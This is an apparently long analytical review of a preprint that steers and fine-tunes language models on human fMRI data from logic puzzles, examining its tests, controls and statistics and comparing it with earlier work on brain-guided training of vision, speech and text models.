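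The validation set has 160 new labelled puzzles, each with its premises in all six possible orders, which makes 960 items. The researchers therefore used more than twice as many labelled puzzles to choose a model as to train it. They did this for both sides of the comparison, so it does not favour the brain data. But the method needed more labelled puzzles than the 70 used for training, and a developer with another 160 could have trained on them instead.

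The validation puzzles come from the same generator as the main test puzzles and use the same lists of adjectives, so the selected version is the one that did best on puzzles very similar to those in the test.

### The test puzzles

The new syllogistic and transitive puzzles use different invented words, names and adjectives from the puzzles people saw in the scanner. The sets have equal numbers of true and false conclusions, and of affirmative and negated ones. Some puzzles have four, five or six premises, more than any puzzle shown in the scanner, and every premise is needed for the answer.

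The researchers tested every puzzle with its premises in every possible order. Language models are often sensitive to order, and a model trained on chains that run in sequence from Ned to Max to Sam to Rob might learn to follow the order of the lines instead of the relations. A puzzle with three premises yields six test items, and one with six premises yields 720.

| Premises | Different puzzles | Orders of each | Test items |
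|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 | 6 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 400 | 24 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 160 | 120 | 19,200 |
| 6 | 80 | 720 | 57,600 |

The largest set of items is the least varied, because all 57,600 six-premise items come from 80 puzzles. The set is good for measuring sensitivity to premise order but less useful for predicting how a model would do on other long puzzles.

Two further tests use other kinds of reasoning. The researchers generated 600 propositional puzzles, which depend on "if" and "or" instead of classes or orderings. They have two premises each and come in three forms, with 200 of each:

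- Modus ponens: if P then Q; P; so Q.
- Modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; so not P.
- Disjunction elimination: P or Q; not P; so Q.

In half of the puzzles, the conclusion is the opposite of what follows, for example "not Q" in the first form.

The other test is FOLIO, an existing collection of logic questions in ordinary English. One question describes a five-storey building in Portland, Oregon, that was built in 1915, along with several irrelevant facts, and the model must judge whether a five-storey building was built in 1915. The researchers used a cleaned version and removed the questions with the answer "Unknown", which left 315 with the answer "True" or "False". These fit the format of the training puzzles, but they never test whether a model can recognise that the premises are not enough to decide the answer.

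### NARF alone

NARF alone improved the accuracy of the six models that the researchers had also steered. These models also improved on puzzles with more premises and on propositional puzzles. The preprint shows most of these results only in charts.

To check whether the gains came from one easy group of puzzles, the researchers divided the three-premise test puzzles into eight subtypes by the kind of puzzle, whether the conclusion contained "not", and whether the answer required two premises or all three. Accuracy rose significantly in seven of the eight. The gain was not significant for syllogistic puzzles with affirmative conclusions that required two premises (p = 0.101), where some models already did well. Five of the six models still improved on these puzzles, one by 12.4 points.

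These tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for improvement, while the study's other comparisons used two-sided tests. A two-sided test would double each p-value, so the results for both subtypes of transitive puzzles with negated conclusions would narrowly miss significance (p = 0.066 and 0.054). With only six models, this matters less than the direction of the results, which was mostly the same across subtypes.

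Each subtype contains as many true conclusions as false ones, and the researchers do not report accuracy separately for the two. A model that had become more likely to answer "False" could therefore improve in many subtypes at once, as with the general direction. The researchers' plots of a layer three quarters of the way through the model are evidence against this being the full explanation, because puzzles with true and false conclusions lay further apart after training. A uniform shift towards "False" would have moved both groups equally.

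### Brain data and labels together

The researchers then compared label training with and without the brain term in ten models, using five training runs for each condition and the same random seeds. On the new syllogistic and transitive puzzles in every premise order, the brain term raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Gains for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 points.

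An average gain of 2.2 points is about one more right answer in every 45 questions. For a model that already answers 90% correctly, that would remove about one in five of its errors, and for a model at 70%, about one in fourteen.

All ten models improved, which would be unlikely if the brain term made no difference. Xiao and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, based on the five pairs of runs. These tests assess whether the gains would recur with other random seeds, but not with recordings from other people.

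The researchers also adjusted the combined method for individual models. They lowered the weight of the brain term for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama2-7B-Chat, they replaced cosine similarity with squared error because it gave slightly better results. For three other models, they left out the three people whose recordings had corrected fewer than 60% of errors in the steering experiments. Llama2-7B-Chat did better when combined training started from the version already trained with NARF alone, and they report that result.

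None of the first three adjustments has an equivalent in label training. If the researchers could choose among several versions of the brain term but had only one version of label training, that extra choice could account for part of a small average gain. The researchers report that label training kept the same settings, but not whether Llama2-7B-Chat had the same head start there. Leaving people out was a cleaner choice because it was based on success rates from six other models.

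The researchers also trained models with recordings from one person at a time, and with groups that grew from one person to ten. Recordings from people who had done better on the puzzles tended to help more. Adding less accurate people to a group of accurate ones did no harm.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that training on labels mainly shapes a model's final layers, while training on brain signals also organises the earlier ones. They traced each puzzle's path through the middle layers and found that the paths for correct and incorrect logic separated more clearly after training on both than after training on labels alone. This is expected, because the brain-signal loss acts directly on those layers. The clearer separation is a plausible reason for the better test results, but the plots alone can't show that it caused them.

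The second collection of scans, from the Human Connectome Project, gave a similar result. Five models learned to compare written descriptions of images, and adding the brain term again improved on label training alone. However, four of the five had already finished label training before they started combined training. Some of their gain could come from this second round of training, unless the label-only versions had one too. The researchers also selected the ten people whose recordings had guided models best.

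### Where "up to 13%" comes from

The largest gain reported in the preprint's abstract is for Mistral-7B-Instruct on the propositional puzzles. The best of its five combined runs scored 83.7%, which is 13.2 points (79 of the 600 puzzles) higher than the 70.5% scored by the best of its five label-only runs.

Comparing the best runs answers a different question from comparing the averages, because the best of several runs depends on how much the runs vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gap between the best runs is then:

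gap between best runs = gap between averages + 1.16 × (s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations with and without brain data. Suppose the averages differed by 8 points, and the runs varied by 6 points with brain data and 2 points without. The best runs would then differ by about 12.6 points. If the runs varied equally on both sides, comparing the best runs would not widen the gap on average. The preprint shows the average results on these puzzles in a chart, and these better indicate what one more training run would produce.

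The propositional test's scores are also harder to interpret because, within each form, the presence of "not" in a conclusion predicts whether it is true. The false conclusion always contains "not" in modus ponens and disjunction elimination, but never in modus tollens. A model that answered "False" whenever the conclusion contained "not", and "True" otherwise, would get every puzzle right in the first two forms and every puzzle wrong in the third, scoring 66.7%. A model that solved the first two forms and guessed on modus tollens would score about 83.3%.

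The two main scores, 70.5% and 83.7%, are close to these two values. That may be a coincidence, since many patterns of errors produce the same totals. Accuracy for each of the three forms would show whether it is. Modus tollens matters most here, because the simple rule fails on it and people in the MIT scans also found it harder.

The transfer is still interesting because none of the training puzzles used "if" or "or", and the meta-analysis behind the brain mask found that arguments using these words involve partly different brain regions from arguments about classes and orderings. The brain data may have improved something that all these puzzles require, such as keeping track of negation. They may also have improved something more general, such as how readily the model answers "False". About two thirds of the answers to the 70 training puzzles are "True", so training on the labels could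 bias a model towards that answer. This bias would lower its accuracy on the generated tests, which are all balanced between "True" and "False".

Combined training also did better than label training on FOLIO, according to the preprint's charts. FOLIO is the most realistic of the tests, with real names and facts and less regular sentences. But it has only 315 questions, so the standard error for a model that gets 70% right is about 2.6 points. Small gains on FOLIO are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across models.

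### Could cheap labels replace the scans?

A short program can generate any number of these puzzles with their answers, while brain recordings require volunteers, a scanner and months of work. If a few hundred extra labelled puzzles gave the same improvement, there would be little practical reason to use the recordings.

Xiao and colleagues tested part of this with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They kept the 70 original puzzles, with their brain data, and added between 32 and 192 generated puzzles that had only labels. At each size, they trained one model on the labels alone and one on the labels plus the brain term. The model with brain data did better across the range, even when the labelled set had grown to 262 puzzles, nearly four times its original size.

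This is good evidence that the recordings did more than make up for a shortage of labels at the smallest scale. It also makes the imbalance in the original answers a less likely explanation for the gain. The added puzzles had equal numbers of true and false conclusions, which lowered the share of "True" answers in the largest set to about 55%, and the gain remained.

The experiment leaves open whether labels could replace the scans. The researchers report the gain from brain data at equal numbers of puzzles. To settle the question, they would need to test whether label training on more puzzles, such as 262 or 5,000, does better than combined training on 70. Going from 70 to 262 takes only 192 extra puzzles, which is very few when a computer generates them in seconds. The experiment also used one model and one random seed, and that model had produced the largest gain on propositional puzzles.

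An alternative that takes even less work is to reorder the premises of the original puzzles. Each puzzle has six possible orders, all with the same answer, so 70 puzzles would become 420 labelled items. Since the tests include every order, these items would be a natural addition to label training, and adding them would fairly test whether the brain data still provide any further benefit.

Xiao and colleagues present brain signals as a complement to other methods, not a replacement for labels. Their result supports this use for small training sets, but it doesn't show how soon the benefit fades as more labels are added. Model builders would need to know that to decide whether the scans are worth paying for.

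### Effects on other abilities

Training a model on a narrow task can damage its other abilities. To check for this, the researchers gave the trained models four standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP have short programming tasks. The scores below are percentages and include some of the largest changes.

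| Model and test | Original | Labels only | Labels and brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, MMLU | 36.84 | 41.08 | 37.39 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, GSM8K | 61.11 | 61.64 | 62.77 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 80.97 | 81.12 | 79.83 |
| Llama3.3-70B, HumanEval | 85.37 | 84.76 | 84.15 |
| Qwen2-72B, MBPP | 63.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |

Most changes were small and went in both directions. Averaged over the ten models, combined training changed the scores by between −0.06 and +0.34 points, depending on the test. NARF alone also did little harm. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on HumanEval rose from 30.49% to 34.76%, which is seven more of the test's 164 tasks.

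Llama2-7B on MMLU is the exception. Label training on the logic puzzles raised its score by 4.24 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers added brain data. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference this large can't be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Label training on logic puzzles more likely made the model better at giving a short answer in the required form than taught it facts about law or medicine. The brain term, or the different starting point used for this model, may have prevented that improvement.

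Training on brain data did not damage the models' general abilities, but it did not improve their general reasoning either. The gains on logic puzzles did not carry over to the multi-step arithmetic problems in GSM8K. After combined training, four models scored higher on GSM8K, five scored lower and one was unchanged. The average difference from label training was about 0.01 points.

### Better answers without a better brain score

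After training towards human brain patterns, the models were more accurate but did not consistently predict brain activity better. Their scores on neural predictivity, the usual measure, rose in some cases and fell in others.

The researchers also calculated the similarity that the brain term is meant to increase. As intended, it rose a great deal after NARF alone and after combined training, while it hardly changed after label training. The explanation must therefore lie in the difference between the two measures.

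The training measure compares the predicted and recorded patterns across all voxels for each puzzle. Predictivity measures whether each voxel's predicted and recorded values rise and fall together across all puzzles, so a model can improve on one measure without changing on the other.

Suppose a model predicts the activity of two voxels for three puzzles. The first voxel's recorded values are 11, 12 and 13, and the model predicts 1, 2 and 3. The second voxel's recorded values are 3, 2 and 1, and the model predicts them exactly. The correlation between predicted and recorded values is 1 for both voxels. But for the first puzzle, the predicted pattern across the two voxels is (1, 3) and the recorded pattern is (11, 3), so their cosine similarity is only about 0.55. Adding 10 to every prediction for the first voxel raises the cosine similarity to 1 for all three puzzles and leaves both correlations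 at 1.

A constant shift of this kind is part of NARF, because the researchers left the intercept out of the training measure, as they had for steering. Predictivity therefore does not measure some of what the brain term rewards. The brain term also acts only on puzzles that the model got wrong, while predictivity covers all of them. If a strong model made only two errors, bringing those two puzzles closer to the human pattern would barely affect a correlation calculated over 70 puzzles.

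Xiao and colleagues add that people make mistakes too, so a model that becomes more accurate may move away from human responses on the puzzles that people got wrong. This is reasonable, although the training used only recordings of people who had answered correctly.

Other work has also found that a model's skill and its match to brain activity can change separately. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) examined four models before and after training on summaries of books. All four matched brain activity better afterwards, but three had not improved at the more basic skill of predicting text. This is the reverse of the logic puzzle result, where skill improved without a better match to brain activity.

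A single score can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati (2026) used prompts and fine-tuning to specialise models in six areas, including reasoning, numbers and social understanding. Each specialised model matched the corresponding brain system better than the other specialised models did, but predictions averaged over brain regions hardly changed. After NARF, the match could similarly have improved in some of the six regions in the reasoning mask and worsened in others. Scoring each region separately before and after training would show whether this happened.

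## Is it the brain data that does the work?

Training on brain data made the models more accurate without consistently making them better at predicting brain activity, so something other than the brain data could have caused the improvement. It could have come from the model itself, because the pushes mostly combine differences that the model already makes between puzzles. It could also have come from the answer key, which the researchers used to pick the puzzles and decide when to stop. In training, an extra target for the middle layers could also act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in a small training set.

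Xiao and colleagues ran several controls to test these explanations.

| Control | Method tested | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of scans | Steering and training | Everything that comes from a brain | The model's structure, the choice of puzzles, the answer key |
| Random directions | Steering | The scans and the map from model to brain | The size limit, the answer key |
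| Random numbers with the real average | Steering | Differences between puzzles in the brain | Each person's average response |
| Voxels from other regions | Steering | The reasoning regions | Real scans of the same people |
| Keeping the intercept | Steering | The shift between average states | All other brain data |
| Labels in place of scans | Training | Everything in the scans except the answer | The correct answer |

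Both methods use the brain data twice, to determine the map from model to voxels and to supply the target pattern for each puzzle. The controls that use random numbers or labels replace the data in both uses at once, so they cannot show which use matters.

### Random numbers in place of scans

In the steering control, the researchers replaced the voxel values with random numbers, fitted new maps and ran the same search for corrections, using three random seeds. The search still used the answer key and repeated checks, so if those explained NARI's success, it would have corrected as many errors with random numbers. It corrected fewer, especially when the researchers allowed only small changes, and this held across all six models. The preprint shows the correction rates only in charts.

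Random numbers do not produce completely random pushes, however. In the formula for the gradient, Yc y measures how closely the target pattern resembles the pattern for every puzzle. A pattern of several hundred random numbers resembles only itself, so for puzzle *q* the weighted sum is roughly:

XcᵀYc y ≈ c(x_q − x̄)

Here x_q is the model's representation of the puzzle, x̄ is the average over all the puzzles, and c is a positive number. This part of the push exaggerates the puzzle's existing differences from the others. With real scans, other puzzles that produced similar brain activity also contribute to the push. NARI's advantage over random numbers therefore measures what the brain's pattern of similarities adds, which is how Xiao and colleagues interpret it.

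But scans also differ from random numbers in other ways. Neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, some puzzles produce a stronger response overall, and all of a person's responses share an average pattern. Shuffling which scan belongs to which puzzle would preserve these features. The random-number control is therefore good evidence that data with the structure of brain scans helps, but weaker evidence that the response to each particular puzzle helps.

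### Random directions

Random directions are an easier baseline to beat. The researchers tried as many random directions as NARI had used, at various lengths up to the same limit, and again counted any right answer as a success.

Most random directions have almost nothing to do with the puzzles. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 (1/√4096) with any given useful direction. If the useful direction lies within the 35 or so dimensions along which the model's representations of the puzzles differ, a random direction within those dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.17 (1/√35), roughly ten times higher. Much of NARI's advantage over random directions may come from searching this smaller space, and passing random numbers through the map also produces directions there.

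This matters most for the general direction, which the researchers compared only with random directions. The random directions hardly changed accuracy at any strength, whereas the brain-derived one usually did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the brain-derived direction acts in a part of the space that is more relevant to reasoning. But an average of successful pushes made from random numbers would act in the same part, and it would also benefit from the answer key. The researchers do not report testing such an average on new puzzles, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the brain data.

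*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* made a harder comparison, between a direction derived from brain recordings and one derived from text. The brain-derived direction had a larger effect on how common the model's words were. It also left the output more natural, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability.

### The average brain response

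Leaving out the intercept raised NARI's success rate at every size limit, but it also helped when the researchers used random numbers. Random numbers average out to about zero, so for squared error the extra push in that case is:

Wᵀb ≈ −WᵀWx̄

This shift barely depends on the average brain response, which is now close to zero. It moves the model away from its own average state, so some of the benefit of dropping the intercept does not come from the brain data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the shift corrects a bias in the model's representations.

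To test whether the average brain response alone was enough, the researchers used random numbers with the same average pattern as the real scans. These had a negligible effect, and the researchers conclude that the differences in brain response between puzzles are necessary.

The test has a weakness, because the map also came from random numbers. That map had no real connection to the brain, so the average response would have changed the model arbitrarily. A better test would keep each person's real map and use that person's average response as the target for every puzzle. If this corrected as many errors as NARI, the response to the individual puzzle would add nothing. The researchers do not report this test.

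### Other brain regions

Voxels from the reasoning regions corrected more errors than voxels from the language or multiple-demand networks. This comparison partly tests whether any real brain data would work, which the comparison with random numbers could not do. If so, all three sets of voxels should have worked about equally well, because they come from scans of the same people, blurred and cleaned in the same way.

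The masks differ in size, which complicates the comparison between them. The researchers took the most responsive 10% of voxels from each mask, so larger masks supplied more voxels. A larger set of voxels gives a steadier pattern, and the preprint does not mention equalising the numbers.

The other complication is that the scans may reveal which button a person pressed. NARI uses only data from people who solved the puzzle, so their button presses match the correct answers. If voxels in the precentral gyrus, part of which controls the hand, registered the press, the scans would contain those answers. Repeating the analysis without the precentral voxels would be a simple check. Even then, other regions could encode the person's decision about the answer, which would be harder to separate from reasoning.

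The comparison between regions also covers only steering. For the logic puzzles, the researchers do not report training models on language or multiple-demand voxels.

### Random numbers in training

Adding random numbers to label training improved accuracy too. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to information in the model's own representations. Another possible reason is that the extra term covers only puzzles the model originally got wrong, so it gives them more weight in training.

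The average gain of 2.2 percentage points over label training is therefore not all due to the brain data. The contribution of the brain data is the remaining difference:

accuracy with labels and brain data − accuracy with labels and random numbers

Xiao and colleagues report that real scans gave significantly larger gains than random numbers, but they show the results only in a chart. Because random numbers also helped, the brain data must have contributed less than the full average gain of 2.2 points. If random numbers had added 0.8 points on average, for example, the brain data would have contributed 1.4. The text includes no comparison with random numbers for the largest gain, 13.2 points on propositional puzzles.

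Regularization probably does not explain everything, since an added brain target does not always help. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), combining fMRI data with labelled examples of moral judgements gave no better accuracy than the labelled examples alone. The models and the task were different, so this is only indirect evidence about logic puzzles.

### Labels in place of scans

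The researchers also replaced the scans with the correct answers, coded as numbers. The models were no more accurate than with random numbers, and in some cases the extra term made training on the labels worse. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the scans supply something the labels do not.

This control may have been weaker than it looks. The paper describes the code as "one-hot", which for two answers would normally mean (1, 0) for "True" and (0, 1) for "False". The two numbers always sum to 1, so a ridge regression gives them equal and opposite weights. Without the intercept, the map predicts a pair of the form (k, −k) for each puzzle.

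| Predicted pair | Target | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| (3, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | −0.71 |

Changing k does not affect the similarity unless k changes sign. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the extra term gives the model no direction in which to improve. Squared error, which the researchers used for two of the ten models in combined training, avoids this problem, but they do not say which measure they used for this control. The extra term made some models worse, so it must have had an effect in those cases, perhaps through squared error or a different code.

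A fairer control would give each answer its own pattern across several hundred artificial voxels, with noise and individual differences like those in the scans. It could also include other simple properties of a puzzle, such as whether its conclusion contains "not". Running this control for steering as well would help, because the researchers report the label control only for training.

### Settings chosen for the brain data

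For several models, the researchers tuned the combined training by changing the weight of the brain term, the measure of similarity, the starting point or the people included. The preprint does not say whether they also tuned these settings for the control, which used random numbers instead of scans. If they reused settings chosen to suit the scans, the comparison would favour the scans.

The size of this advantage depends on how much the results vary by chance. If the average of five training runs has a standard error of 0.5 points, choosing the better of two equally good settings would add about 0.28 points to the reported accuracy, and choosing the best of four would add about 0.51. The smallest gain for any model was 0.5 points, so the advantage could matter for individual models, but it could hardly account for gains of several points.

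For Qwen3-4B, Gemma2-9B-it and Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, the researchers left out three people whose recordings had worked poorly for steering. To make the control equivalent, they could generate ten sets of random numbers and leave out the three that worked worst.

### Ten different brains

The correlation of 0.61 between a person's accuracy and steering success (p = 0.059) came mostly from two Llama models. With only ten people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong.

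A strong relation would still have more than one possible explanation. People who answer more accurately may have clearer traces of correct reasoning in their brain activity. Or people who pay attention and lie still in the scanner may both get more answers right and produce cleaner scans.

For each person, Xiao and colleagues plotted how similar the brain responses to the 34 transitive puzzles were to one another. These patterns of similarity varied from person to person, no doubt partly because each person saw each puzzle only once. Even so, each person's recordings corrected at least 52% of the errors they could be used on. Either the ten brains share a useful pattern beneath the noise, or many different patterns would work, which would make the brain data much less special.

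Xiao and colleagues added people's data one person at a time, and they liken these tests to a leave-one-out analysis, which repeats an experiment without each person in turn. The tests suggest that no single person is responsible for the result, but they don't show that the brain data is, because combining more sets of random numbers might raise accuracy in the same way.

The gains were uneven when the researchers trained on one person's scans at a time. Comparing each person's scans with random numbers in these runs could help show whether the result would extend to other people. If the scans did better for all ten people, a sign test, which counts only how often one side does better, would give p = 0.002. Nine out of ten would give p = 0.02, and eight would give p = 0.11, which is not significant.

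### The Human Connectome Project

Xiao and colleagues used the second set of scans to test whether the method depends on one experiment. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned more than 1,000 people as they compared pairs of images in its relational task. The researchers randomly selected 20 of these people, whose accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%. They labelled the shapes and textures by hand so that the models could receive them as text.

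NARI corrected around 80% of the errors across five models. It did significantly better than random numbers and random directions over the range of size limits. This supports the steering result, since the people, the task and the form of the material were all different.

However, it does not repeat the comparison between brain regions. The researchers took these voxels from the multiple-demand network, which had worked less well than the reasoning regions in the main experiment. They chose the voxels that responded more to the relational task than to simple matching. These two tasks are more closely matched than the two compared in the main experiment, judging a conclusion and reading premises.

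The training result is harder to interpret. The researchers chose ten of the 20 people by how well steering with their recordings had worked, and applied the brain term only to questions that steering had corrected. The models trained on the labels for all 96 questions in the project's files, but only 47 of those questions had been used in the scans of these 20 people. The weight of the brain term ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, depending on the model.

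Adding the brain term improved accuracy over label training in this task as well. But Xiao and colleagues do not report training with random numbers here. Random numbers had helped in the main experiment, so some or all of this gain might not depend on the brain data.

### A shift towards one answer

The models may have improved just by becoming more willing to answer "False", and comparing scans with random numbers does not rule this out. Because the researchers left out the intercept, both versions push all puzzles of one kind partly in the same direction. This shared push depends on the model's average state and, with scans, also on the person's average response. The scans might therefore do better only because their push happens to suit the model's bias.

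Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from bias, offers a way to check:

d′ = z(share of valid conclusions accepted) − z(share of invalid conclusions accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a higher d′ means the model is better at telling valid from invalid conclusions. In the earlier example of a shift towards "False", the model went from accepting 95% of valid conclusions and 55% of invalid ones to accepting 84% and 30%. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, but its d′ stayed at about 1.52.

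Xiao and colleagues combine true and false conclusions when they report accuracy by type of puzzle, so readers cannot calculate d′ from the preprint. Calculating it would only require counting the models' existing answers separately for true and false conclusions.

### Shuffled scans and other models

The most important control missing from the study is shuffling, which pairs each puzzle with the brain response to a different puzzle. Shuffling preserves the noise, the correlations between voxels and the average response, and removes only the connection between a puzzle and the brain activity it produced. If shuffled scans worked as well as correctly matched ones, the benefit would have to come from general properties of brain data.

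Brain data could plausibly help even when the recordings are matched to the wrong inputs. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties* (2019), Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues trained networks to classify images while also imitating recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The recordings improved accuracy, but shuffled recordings, with each neuron's responses assigned to the wrong images, worked almost as well. Random numbers did worse than either.

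The networks' mistakes followed a similar pattern. With no brain data, 22.8% of errors were near misses, such as confusing a hamster with a mouse. The share was 23.9% with both real and shuffled recordings. If Federer and colleagues had compared the real recordings only with random numbers, they might have concluded that the monkeys' responses to particular images were responsible. The logic study compares its brain data only with random numbers.

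Real scans can pass the stricter test, at least for speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models on scans of people listening to stories. Training on correctly matched scans improved the models on nearly all later tasks. When they shuffled blocks of the scans so that brain activity no longer matched the audio, training generally left the models worse at those tasks than the original models.

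Moussa and colleagues also tried replacing the scans with representations from a speech model about nine times larger. The scans generally worked better, except on emotion recognition. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) includes a similar control, with representations from Llama2-7B in place of brain responses.

For the logic puzzles, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct would be an obvious source of such targets, since it solved 68 of the 70. Its representations have no scanner noise and could be generated for any number of new puzzles. If they helped a smaller model as much as the scans did, there would be little practical reason to use brain data. Xiao and colleagues do not report this control or the shuffled one.

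*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares two models, one whose match with the brain was deliberately reduced and a control that kept its match. The first did worse on language tasks, particularly those involving meaning and grammar. A similar comparison for logic would show whether reducing a model's match with the brain's reasoning regions makes it worse at deduction.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the logic study. The journal published a commentary alongside the paper, according to the article on 网易. Xiao and colleagues have released their code, and both sets of scans are public, so other researchers could run the shuffled control without scanning anyone.

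## Has brain data improved AI before, and could it help stronger models?

By 2014, researchers were already using brain recordings to shape how computers represent language. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) cites an early case in which Fyshe and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers that also had to predict brain activity. Other groups have since trained vision, speech and text models on recordings from mice, monkeys and people, and several of these models improved at their tasks.

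### Vision models that are harder to fool

Random noise that hardly bothers a person can ruin an image classifier's accuracy. An attacker can also change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the classifier mislabel it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used brain recordings from mice to make classifiers more resistant to both noise and adversarial examples.

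In each experiment, the mice looked at 5,100 grey photographs while the researchers recorded about 8,000 nerve cells at once in the primary visual cortex. For each pair of photographs, Li and colleagues calculated how similar the cells' responses were. They then trained a network to classify a different set of images, and added a penalty if the similarities it found between the mice's photographs differed from those in the mice's brains:

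L = L_task + α L_similarity

L_task is the usual loss for wrong classifications, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike the method in the logic study, this one needs no map from the network's numbers to individual parts of the brain. Li and colleagues argue that if a network and such a map are trained together, the map can make up for differences between the network and the brain, so the network may change less. Xiao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing their map before training starts.

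Under the heaviest noise, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. It did slightly worse on clean images. For adversarial examples, the researchers measured how large a change it took to fool each network, so higher numbers are better:

| Training | Median change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
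| With similarities from another vision network | 0.0028 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With real mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

More than half of the improvement remained after shuffling. Federer and colleagues found something similar with monkeys, so in both experiments much of the benefit did not depend on matching each recording to the right image. Adversarial training, which shows a network altered images while it learns, worked more than eight times better than the mouse data on this measure. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can leave a network weaker against kinds of alteration it hasn't seen.

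Xiao and colleagues also cite later work by Dapello and colleagues that used brain signals to make vision models more resistant to adversarial examples. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports a modest benefit from human electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

### Training language models on brain activity

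Schwartz and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, to predict brain activity better. They used functional MRI (fMRI) scans of nine people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of eight, taken as they read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel shown one word every half second. The training improved the model's predictions. A version tuned on one person's scans also predicted other people's brain activity better than the original BERT did, so what it had learned was not specific to one brain.

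The researchers ran two of their models on a standard set of language tests to check that the training had done no harm. Most scores hardly changed. The largest gain was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the closest of these tests to deduction. The original BERT scored 61.0% on it, according to another group's published results. A model trained on MEG and then fMRI scored 65.4%, or about 12 more right answers out of 277, but one trained on both together scored only 62.0%. Schwartz and colleagues concluded only that brain data may or may not help with such tasks.

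Moussa and colleagues found clearer benefits in speech models, but only when the scans matched the audio. The scans came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio show. The models had about 90 million parameters, and the brain-tuning data was less than 0.7% of the size of their original training data. After brain tuning, one model, HuBERT, performed nearly as well as a version with 320 million parameters.

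The results for Whisper, another of the speech models, resemble those of the logic study. Whisper improved substantially at later tasks, but its overall match with the brain's language regions did not rise significantly. In the other two types of model, the match rose by about 30%.

Moussa and colleagues also replaced the scans with representations from Llama2-7B, a text model. For one speech model, the representations worked slightly better than the scans on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. The researchers take this as a sign that the scans improve how the model represents meaning. The result also suggests that a text model can provide some of the same benefit without brain scans.

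Researchers can also test whether a match with the brain matters by removing it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva trained versions of BERT, GPT2 and a small Llama model to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. They attached a component that learned to predict fMRI scans from the model's representations. Normally, training such a component also corrects the model, so that its representations become more useful for predicting the scans. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of those corrections, so the representations became less useful even as the component kept learning to predict the scans. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order, which left their match with the brain largely intact.

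The control models did better overall on more than 200 language datasets. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT2, it fell just short of significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055), and the results with the other set were inconsistent. The control models did better in all five areas tested, including reasoning, but none of these differences was significant when averaged over models and datasets.

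Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model's match with the brain is important for its language ability. But brain activity during reading depends on grammar and on what the words mean, so changing a model's representations until they can't be used to predict that activity also removes some information about grammar and meaning. Losing that information would make the model worse even if resembling a brain had no value in itself.

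They also trained models to match brain data more closely. These models did better than the control models in every setting and better than the original models in most. The comparison with the original models matters more to a developer, who would start with one of them.

### Learning categories from one example

In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked at how well vision models learn a category from a single picture. For example, a model might see one swan labelled "bird" and then have to recognise that an owl is also a bird.

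Larger models were more accurate on specific objects but not on broad categories. When one type of model grew from 22 million to 304 million parameters, its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on specific objects but fell from 54.4% to 52.8% on broad categories. The researchers suspected that the models could tell objects apart but had not learned how the objects relate to one another.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained models to organize objects the way people's brains do. They treated the objects as points in a network, linked by similarity, and adjusted each model until its network resembled the one from fMRI scans. Nobody has to be in a scanner while the model learns, despite the phrase "brain-in-the-loop".

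After training on 150 kinds of object, the models did better on 50 kinds left out of that training. At telling living from non-living things after one example of each, a model called CLIP improved by 20.5% on average and did better than versions with 4.9 times more parameters. The models also got better at predicting which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out. Their agreement with people rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

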